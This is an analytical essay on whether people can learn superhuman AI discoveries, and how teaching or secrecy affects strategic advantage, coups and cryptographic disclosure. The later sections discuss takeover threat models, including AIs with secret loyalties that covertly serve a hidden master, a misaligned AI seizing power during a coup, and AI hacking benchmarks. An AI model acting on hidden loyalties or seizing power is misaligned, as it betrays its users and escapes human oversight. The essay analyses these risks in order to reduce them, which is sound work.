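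Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, improved every model's score. A language model proposes a general feature, such as being ahead in material, and a computer counts how often it occurs in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. That feature occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so it is worth keeping. After 100 rounds, the method picks the tested features that best fit the move in question. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of all.

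These scores are more useful for comparing explanations than for measuring how often each one is right. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, because it would get some of each kind right, while a rule that gets every position of one kind wrong scores zero. Press and Golubev found that features with higher scores also agreed with Stockfish more often about which continuation was better.

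Fifteen titled chess players were less decisive. They compared pairs of explanations and chose BinProp's in 59.9% of their 232 answers, but the margin of error included no preference. Nobody tested whether they played better afterwards. BinProp finds human ideas that fit Stockfish's move, but it doesn't reveal how Stockfish chose that move. This may be enough for a student but would be much less useful to someone checking Stockfish's reasoning.

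### Why games may flatter the result

Go and chess are unusually good subjects to learn from a machine. As Dean points out, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. An opening that was sound in 2017 is still sound now, and a player can try it out in an evening. By contrast, an epidemiologist who learned from an AI how to contain outbreaks would have few chances to practise. The next virus might spread differently, and people would change their behaviour in response to the measures. If a lesson failed, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had been wrong, the student had misunderstood, or the world had changed.

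Teaching may be easier in one respect than it looks from games. Go players had to work out the reasons for a move themselves, but a language model that is itself the expert could answer a student's questions, especially if its developers had trained it to teach. Press and Golubev's models were explaining another program's choices, and a model might be better at explaining its own.

The Go programs were also free. Choi and colleagues describe research by Gaessler and Piezunka on early chess computers, the first of which cost $200 in 1977, or about $1,000 in today's money. Players in Western Europe had access to them from that year, but Soviet players only from 1989. Those machines were still weaker than the best players, and only people who played worse than the machines benefited.

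A superhuman program could spread just as slowly if its owner charged a high price or kept it private. In 2016, DeepMind published a scientific article about how AlphaGo worked but did not release the program. Professionals could study the article and AlphaGo's public games, but the quality of their openings stayed about the same for eleven months, until Leela's developer gave them a program they could use at home.

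## Does teaching people shrink a decisive strategic advantage?

The *diffusion argument* is that when people can learn the basis of an advantage, its holder will eventually lose that advantage. Leela ended DeepMind's monopoly on superhuman Go, but DeepMind lost little because skill at Go doesn't help anyone take over a country. Losing a monopoly would matter far more if the AI specialised in weapons or hacking.

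Suppose an AI works out how to make small drones almost invisible to radar and explains the trick to its owner's engineers. Some of them will change jobs, and a few may sell what they know. A rival who learns the trick can build the same drones, or build a radar that detects them, which may cost less than matching the fleet. Engineers elsewhere can also improve on the idea without the owner hearing about it. To prevent this, the owner has to keep the engineers quiet, sell nothing that gives the trick away, and do without everyone else's improvements. The engineers couldn't leak the trick if the AI's method were too opaque for them to understand.

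In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes and opposes a broader version of this view. On that view, AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing at once and acquiring one another's technology by trade or theft. The leader would always have rivals only slightly weaker than itself, which could form coalitions against it.

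### Leaks between projects

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute about such leaks that the two began on a blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this likely, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

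Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was among the first to understand what computers could do, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. By this reasoning, a company that cuts itself off from that community loses more by missing those insights than it gains by keeping its own improvements secret.

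Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when competitors need one another's products and when information leaks, especially if shared standards help people use the leaked information. He thinks leaks explain why the gains from farming and industry were more evenly spread than those from earlier changes. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, but people who came late to farming or industry could still gain a great deal by copying. He therefore expected AI to speed up growth worldwide, unless the barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

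Opaque superiority might be that exception. If an AI's ideas are as far beyond human experts as human ideas are beyond chimpanzees, Hanson's own reasoning suggests people would be left behind.

Yudkowsky replied that sharing would be difficult even between machines. If two AIs with identical code each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. An AI could therefore improve its own code much more easily than sell the improvement to another AI, and the benefits would stay with the AI that made it. Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards. In his view, developers who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their work.

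Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about people. He thought that even if AIs traded ideas freely, humans would be like a country that could not adopt any of the new technology. He called the barrier to sharing cognitive improvements with biological humans "essentially absolute". He meant improvements to how a mind works, which nobody can install in a brain. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts learned ideas about chess but did not acquire AlphaZero's way of thinking, so their example doesn't refute him. It does show that people can use some of a machine's discoveries without thinking like it does.

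He also doubted that a very fast AI would bother to teach. It might have to spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to someone who could barely grasp it, and get only a slow and probably wrong answer in return. This is a good reason to think AIs would not teach people for profit. The argument is weaker if developers build an AI to teach, or if the AI wants to help people.

By 2011, Hanson had concluded that the main issue was the size of the undiscovered insights into thinking itself. If many powerful ones remain, an AI that uses one of them might find the next before everyone else combined, and so on. Hanson expects such insights to be rare, because most of the value of past innovation has come from many small improvements. His case for leaks and his case for small insights support each other, since a rival loses little by missing one small insight.

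### How a front-runner stays ahead

A leader does not need to prevent leaks if rivals cannot use them in time. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains this with the crossover, the point after which an AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others. Suppose a project takes nine months to go from roughly human-level AI to the crossover, and three more to reach an AI far beyond human ability. A rival follows six months behind, which may be an ordinary gap between competitors. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival does not reach even the crossover until month 15.

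In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*) points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is therefore probably improving at a similar pace, and the leader can pull away only later.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano argued that it would be hard for a small project to dominate. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output, about $10 trillion or roughly an eighth of the total at the time. Christiano also thought that governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than to let it take theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give someone a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason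 to treat AI as exceptional.

Kokotajlo disagrees, because the value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. In the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its rivals' might have been able to defeat them. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, a three-year lead could give the same advantage, and leaks would have to spread ten times as fast to offset it. Machines might speed up parts of this spread, such as analysing a stolen design, but a spy still needs years to rise through a rival organisation and an engineer still needs time to learn.

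### A simple model of the gap

A simple model helps show how much the teaching would have to achieve. None of these writers proposed it, and it leaves out a lot.

Suppose an AI produces *r* insights per month. People need *d* months before they can use a new insight, and they can absorb at most *a* insights per month. The gap is the number of insights that the AI has and people don't.

If *a* is at least *r*, people are always *d* months behind, and the gap settles at *r* × *d*. If *a* is smaller than *r*, the gap after *t* months is *rt* − *a*(*t* − *d*) once the initial delay has passed, and it grows by *r* − *a* every month without limit. The table shows the results for an AI that produces 10 insights a month and people who need three months to start using them. The threshold for domination, a gap of 60, is arbitrary.

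| Insights people can absorb each month | Gap after one year | Monthly growth of the gap | When the gap reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 0 | Never |
| 8 | 48 | 2 | Month 18 |
| 4 | 84 | 6 | Month 8 |
| 0 (fully opaque) | 120 | 10 | Month 6 |

Teaching prevents domination only when people can keep up. If they absorb 8 insights a month, they gain a year compared with the opaque case. If they absorb 4, they gain only two months, although all of the AI's insights are teachable. Real experts could plausibly fall behind like this. Almost three years after they got a superhuman program, Go professionals had closed less than half of the gap between their openings and the program's, even though the rules of Go never change.

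Better explanations might shorten the delay, but a shorter delay helps much less when people are already learning as fast as they can. If people can absorb 12 insights a month, halving the delay to six weeks cuts the gap from 30 insights to 15. If they can absorb only 4, the gap after a year falls from 84 to 78.

The model also illustrates Kokotajlo's point with numbers. Suppose the AI speeds up to 100 insights a month and people somehow stay three months behind. The lag in time is unchanged, but people now have 300 insights to catch up on, ten times as many as before and as many as the AI used to produce in two and a half years.

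Real insights differ in value. If one is worth more than the other 119 put together, it matters a great deal whether people learn that one. People could do better than the table suggests by choosing the most useful 4 out of every 10, or worse if later insights build on earlier ones that nobody had time to learn. The model also treats people as a single group. If only the owner's employees take the lessons, the gap between the AI and people may close while the owner's lead over everyone else stays the same.

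### Time to use the lead

A lead is decisive only if its holder can act on it before others catch up. If the owner of the drone trick needs six months to build a fleet, rivals who learn the trick three months after the owner may have defences ready soon after the first drones fly. But if the trick is software that shuts down a rival's radar, the owner can use it the same day, almost three months before rivals learn it.

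The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Joshua Fox suggested in KatjaGrace's reading group that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another participant doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Whichever of them was right, knowing how to make the bomb was clearly not enough for domination. The United States would also have needed enough bombs and planes, and a government prepared to use them.

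Someone else in the group observed that a government would probably not try to take over the world if it had even odds of succeeding or being destroyed. An AI that cared only about the average outcome might consider that gamble worthwhile.

Shrinking a lead can also be dangerous. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a nuclear bomb. If one country is about to get superintelligence three months before another, the leader has a strong incentive to use it at once, and the follower has an incentive to do something drastic first, such as attacking the leader's data centres. A leader who sees teaching shrink its advantage is under similar pressure. Teaching is therefore safer if it starts early and keeps the gap small than if it starts when one side is already close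 to domination.

### What people do not get from a lesson

People who learn an AI's discoveries do not gain its speed, computing power, ability to run many copies of itself, or ability to discover more. Yudkowsky points out that many competitors can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can keep others from using them.

A human expert who had learned every hacking technique that current AI models use would still be much slower and more expensive than the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 for 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.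 A thousand attempts would cost about $85,000, and the model could make them at the same time. One human expert would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to make as many. Two models have since finished the whole attack, one in six out of ten attempts and the other in seven, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

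Defenders are in a better position than this comparison suggests. If an AI teaches a company's staff about a flaw in their software, they can stop every copy that relies on the flaw with a single fix. The diffusion argument is strongest in cases like this, because countering an idea can take much less work than using it. It is weaker where speed and numbers decide the outcome, as they might in a contest to design and produce new weapons.

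Teaching also does not stop the AI from making discoveries. In the model, even people who keep up with everything remain 30 insights behind for as long as the AI keeps working, so teaching stops their disadvantage from growing but does not remove it.

Hanson noted that any team building AI can use the speed of computer chips. So speed may give machines an advantage over people without giving one AI company a lead over another. A company's lead over its rivals depends more on who has the best models and the most computing power than on what human experts have learned.

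### Four years to copy a bomb

People can also know a method without being able to carry it out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which people have but have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files.

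The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much skill it would take. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb and a sketch with measurements. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project top priority, and his physicists were among the most sophisticated in Europe. They were only trying to copy the American design, but it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

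Missing skills were only part of the reason, because the war had also devastated the Soviet Union and producing plutonium there took an enormous effort. Britain's attempt to copy the design also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the original bomb. It ran into many practical problems and produced a noticeably different weapon. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed, but its engineers still had to learn to operate it, and they had not finished when the country lost the Gulf War in 1991.

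These cases suggest that the delay in the model should include the time people need to put an idea into practice. The Soviets had the design from Fuchs before the first American test, but they didn't have a bomb until four years after it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs besides knowledge, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. An AI could therefore teach a small country everything about weapons design without making it much stronger.

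But practical difficulties also slow down the leader. An AI that invents a better weapon in an hour still needs people or robots who can make it, and its owner's engineers have no experience with it either. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers who had programs of up to a million lines to help them. The designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, and no more than a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced. If the owner needs two years to learn to build something, rivals have that long to find out about it.

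An AI that teaches well might shorten the delay for everyone. Laboratory scientists often learn a difficult procedure by working beside someone who already knows it. An AI that watched through a camera and corrected each mistake might do part of this teaching, although we can't tell from the history of the bomb how well. MacKenzie and Spinardi also warn that their argument has limits, because people who took short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly, as South Africa's programme did to some extent.

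### Opaque abilities spread too

The diffusion argument is wrong to treat opacity as a barrier to copying. When experienced bomb designers retire, they take with them whatever they could not write down. But a neural network stores all its skills, including those that nobody can explain, in a file of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies or steals the file gets those skills without having to learn anything.

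Rivals can also reach the same abilities on their own, because they work with similar methods and data. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out around the same time and performed about equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks.

Another route is *distillation*, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Suppose an AI is remarkably good at predicting which companies will fail, and nobody understands how it does it. A competitor could buy 100,000 of its predictions and train a second model to reproduce them. The second model might learn to predict failures almost as well, even though still nobody would know how. This largely avoids the difficulty in Yudkowsky's example of the apple, because the second model does not need the first model's concepts. It can form its own while learning to give similar answers.

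Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking tests as some support for the charge. This support is weak, because a company with less computing power might also lag without having copied anyone.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and run the models. AISI measured how long these open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, almost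 seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for models released from January to September 2025. An earlier AISI report used external data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models, not specific to hacking, at 4 to 8 months.

In the later joint study, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The study does not give a lag in months, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* allows a rough estimate. By the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of the scenarios in one difficult set of hacking tests. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. This suggests that Kimi K3 was around half a year or less behind closed models in solving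 its first scenarios, but it doesn't show how far behind the best closed models it is.

These figures weaken the claim that opacity preserves an owner's lead. Suppose, as in the model, that an AI produces 10 insights a month and people can learn none of them. After a year, people are 120 insights behind. But anyone can run an open-weight model, and one that is 4 to 7 months behind the AI is missing only 40 to 70 insights. Its users would be at a smaller disadvantage than people who had no such model but learned 4 insights a month from the AI, because those people would be 84 behind.

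However, copies of an opaque AI do not help people understand it. They may stop one company from dominating the others, but could still leave every company dependent on AIs that none of them can check. If those AIs were misaligned in similar ways, perhaps because their developers had distilled them from the same model, spreading them more widely would not protect anyone.

A lag of a few months is also reassuring only if progress is slow enough. On Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours, a rival four months behind would be too far behind to matter. Even a much milder acceleration could outweigh the narrowing that AISI found. At 10 insights a month, a lag of 6 to 10 months amounts to 60 to 100 insights, and a lag of 4 to 7 months amounts to 40 to 70. If the pace doubled in the meantime, the shorter lag would amount to 80 to 140. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview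 and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. It does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

Averages can also hide gaps in the abilities that matter most. In one part of the joint study, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But to take over a computer, attackers need to be able to run any code they choose on it. The best models managed to do this with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 with none.

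## Who gains power when superhuman knowledge is kept secret or spread?

When an AI can teach people what it has discovered, its owner decides, at least at first, who gets the lessons. Suppose a president's office has an AI that can predict which army officers would obey an illegal order. If nobody can follow its reasoning, the president gets a list of names and has to trust it. If the AI can explain which signs to look for, the president and five aides might learn to judge officers themselves and keep the method secret. But if somebody published the method, generals, judges and journalists could apply it to the latest promotions and work out what the president was planning.

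If only five aides know a teachable method, they can use it to prepare a coup. The method would be just as teachable if five million people knew it, but plenty of them would be in a position to stop a coup.

| | Nobody understands the discovery | An inner circle learns it | Many people learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Whoever controls the AI or a copy | The circle, even without the AI | Anyone with the means to act on it |
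| Whom do the users have to trust? | The AI | One another | Nobody in particular |
| What can outsiders do? | Judge the results or copy the AI | Little, until somebody talks | Build defences and recognise its use |
| Who gains most? | The AI's controller, or the AI itself if it is misaligned | The circle | Defenders if countering it is easier than using it, otherwise attackers |

### AI-enabled coups

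In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills needed for a coup, such as planning strategy, designing weapons and hacking. Nobody is known to have staged a coup like this, so their case rests on reasoning about future systems. Whether an AI's abilities are opaque or teachable affects each of the dangers they describe, though they don't make this distinction.

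Even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, as Davidson and colleagues point out in their summary of *AI-enabled coups*. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out decrees, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work while answering only to the leader.

A robot can guard a palace whether or not anyone understands how it makes decisions, so making AI teachable does not directly prevent a ruler from using robots as guards. But it can help people keep some leverage. Suppose an AI runs the national electricity grid in a way no engineer can follow. If the president misused the AI, parliament could not take it away without risking a blackout. If engineers had learned the AI's methods, they could run the grid without it, perhaps less well, and parliament could switch it off. The engineers would have to stay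 in practice, because even well-taught engineers would be of little use if they had lost their jobs five years earlier.

Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve its users but really serves somebody else. Such an AI has a hidden aim, as a misaligned AI might, but a person put it there deliberately. For example, an army's planning system might send the regiments most likely to resist a coup on exercises far away in the week its secret master plans to stage one.

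Opacity makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. If no officer can follow the system's planning, the exercises look like another odd decision by a system that is usually right. Officers who had learned how it plans could see that there was no good reason for the exercises. That would be enough for them to keep the regiments at home, even though they still wouldn't know whom the system served.

Opacity is a problem for the plotters too. A chief executive who orders an engineer to install a secret loyalty in an AI can't easily check that the AI isn't loyal to the engineer instead.

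Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought from four suppliers, a loyalty hidden in one supplier's products would affect only part of its equipment. But past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside, so a quarter of the equipment could be enough for a coup.

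The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. This could happen if one project gets far ahead of the others, or if a few people within the leading project keep its best system for themselves.

If the system's abilities are opaque, the people using it have to go back to it for every decision. Each use may leave a record for an auditor to find, and whoever controls the computers could cut off their access. People who have privately learned an insight from the system can apply it on their own, even after losing access.

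Secrets are harder to keep when more people understand them. If each of five aides has a 5% chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. With 50 aides it is about 92%. A leader who relies on an opaque AI may not need any aides who understand the secret. Opacity is therefore more dangerous than private teaching in a country that depends on whistleblowers, but the reverse is true if the country depends on controlling access to the machines.

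A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. An attempted coup would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. This risk is greatest when the plotters can't follow what the AI is doing. It might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead, exposing the public to the risk of both a human coup and an AI takeover.

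### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them. Much of it depends on problems that computers can't solve in any reasonable time, so a person who privately learned to solve one could read other people's secrets. In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in this mathematics, and the systems' owners had to decide whom to tell.

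In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Claude worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version of HAWK, the weakness cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from consideration as a US standard. Publication worked well here because nobody yet relied on HAWK, so attackers could not use the weakness to steal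 from anyone.

Willison (2026) quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at this. The world was already moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, new methods meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and was still choosing some of those methods.

By October, outsiders suspected that the companies had stopped telling everyone what they found. Birch noticed that none of the hundreds of mathematics papers OpenAI had published were about cryptography. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people misread this remark as news that somebody had already broken something.

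Anthropic then tried telling a few outsiders first. On 16 November it shared results about lattices with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies in several countries that advises on how to disclose a break. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic published the results on 30 November. The same day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new quantum attack would require vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach.

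News of the results spread even though only a few people had been shown them. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before publication, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems. One cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, though he added that it did not concern RSA.

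Two days later, in a more serious announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum methods faster, and eight technology companies backed the call. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected attacks to improve.

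In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies on the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

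On 3 December the Financial Times reported that the discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security".

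Investors had to guess. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. They also quote an American official saying that people did not need to hoard food.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the story in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also announced that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

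### What the secrecy achieved

The public doesn't know whether anybody understands these weaknesses or has only confirmed that they are real. Whitehouse's word "valid" could mean either. In both cases, only a small circle has the knowledge. The Rupture Brief complains that two AI companies and the officials they consult are turning it into private property.

The circle includes the NSA, which has a reason to want such knowledge kept secret. It protects American government networks, but it also intercepts foreign communications. Switching to new cryptography protects messages sent after the switch, but not those an intelligence agency has already recorded and stored in the hope of reading them one day. As Martin mentions, some encrypted data could still do damage if somebody decrypts it ten years from now. There is no public evidence that the new weaknesses would let a government read stored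 messages, or that any government has used them to do so, but outsiders have no way to find out.

The secrecy hurt defenders less than one might expect, because a bank, for example, can adopt the new standards without learning what was wrong with the old ones. The companies say the new standards rely on different mathematics that doesn't have the weaknesses they found. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

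Because the flaw and the remedy are separate in this case, the companies could share the remedy without revealing the flaw. This weakens the case for teaching everyone everything. People debating openness often overlook this option and treat knowledge as something an owner either shares or withholds in full.

The separation wasn't complete, however. Suppose a hospital has 40 systems and can afford to replace ten of them next year. Nobody will tell it which ten depend on the weak algorithms. It also has to take the warning on trust, and the warnings differed on how worried people should be.

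The dates are hard to interpret too. The NCSC still asks British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, three and a half years after the two companies intend to finish. The companies may know something that should worry everyone else, or they may be more attractive targets or able to move faster. The NCSC received a briefing about the same discovery and kept its timetable, which makes the first explanation seem less likely.

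The standards to which people are now moving may not stay secure either. The lattice results from November concern some of them, and the CIRG expects researchers to improve that attack. It therefore recommends systems that let people quickly replace one cryptographic scheme with another, so that an organisation can benefit from even a vague warning.

More importantly, such a secret may not last long. Two companies found these weaknesses separately, so neither had exclusive knowledge even before any announcement. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pair of cryptographers in California also separately proved the same result in July, both using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. That is weaker evidence, because both groups had the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic have different models, although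 they train them in similar ways.

If two American companies can find a weakness, a Chinese company or a foreign intelligence agency may find it too. Suppose five other groups are capable of finding it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 23% within six months and about 88% within four years. These numbers are invented, but the chance of discovery would rise over time with other numbers too. Secrecy can protect people for months while they repair their systems, but it will probably fail if the repairs take years.

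### Knowledge that is dangerous to spread

The announcement itself may have shortened the time available. In a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, Bostrom discusses the risks of spreading true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Detailed information, like the blueprint of a bomb, can be dangerous, but so can a general idea, or drawing attention to something that people could already have known. An enemy who has to search through thousands of possibilities learns a great deal from seeing where a well-informed person is looking.

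In December, the companies announced that AI can find new weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they didn't publish instructions that others could follow. Codebreakers who had thought such a search hopeless might now start one. The companies could have avoided this only by saying nothing, but then far fewer people would have hurried to replace the weak algorithms.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the extreme case of dangerous knowledge. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from simple materials. Bostrom says only that nobody has ruled out a black ball and that humanity has no way to un-invent a technology.

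In such a world, teaching everyone would be a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would use a certain method to kill as many people as possible. If 1,000 people know the method, the chance that at least one of them would use it this way is about 0.1%. With a million people it is about 63%, and with ten million it is practically 100%. If a drug company taught the method only to 1,000 carefully chosen scientists, the chance might be even lower than 0.1%.

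The calculation exaggerates the danger of most knowledge. It is based on the assumption that knowledge is enough to cause harm, but the builders of the first atomic bombs also needed plutonium and years of practice. It also leaves out what the other 999,999 people would do with the knowledge. If the method were a way to poison a reservoir, some of them would work for water companies and would start testing for the poison. A black ball is by definition a case in which such efforts don't help enough.

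Bostrom's possible remedies for the spread of dangerous knowledge include surveillance thorough enough to catch people before they act, and much stronger global governance. He recognises that governments could abuse these powers. A state that could watch everyone closely enough to prevent a single disaster could also identify everyone who opposed it. These remedies would therefore concentrate a great deal of power in very few hands.

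Opaque AI does not avoid this dilemma, since people can use a copy without understanding it. An opaque AI that breaks into hospital computers for anyone who asks might be as dangerous as one that teaches people how to do it, and criminals could use it without any training.

### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried giving an ability to defenders first, rather than keeping it to themselves or giving it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software.

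Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had good reason to be careful about attackers, but it is less certain how much defenders gained from their head start.

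The head start was also short. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In September, OpenAI similarly announced a broad release of its Astra model but initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

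Arrangements like these let a company choose who gets protection. A large browser maker is a more obvious choice than a small town's waterworks. The waterworks may still benefit, because if the browser maker uses the AI to find a flaw and then repairs it, everybody who uses the browser gets the repair. But the waterworks is worse off if its pumps run on old software that nobody in the programme is responsible for.

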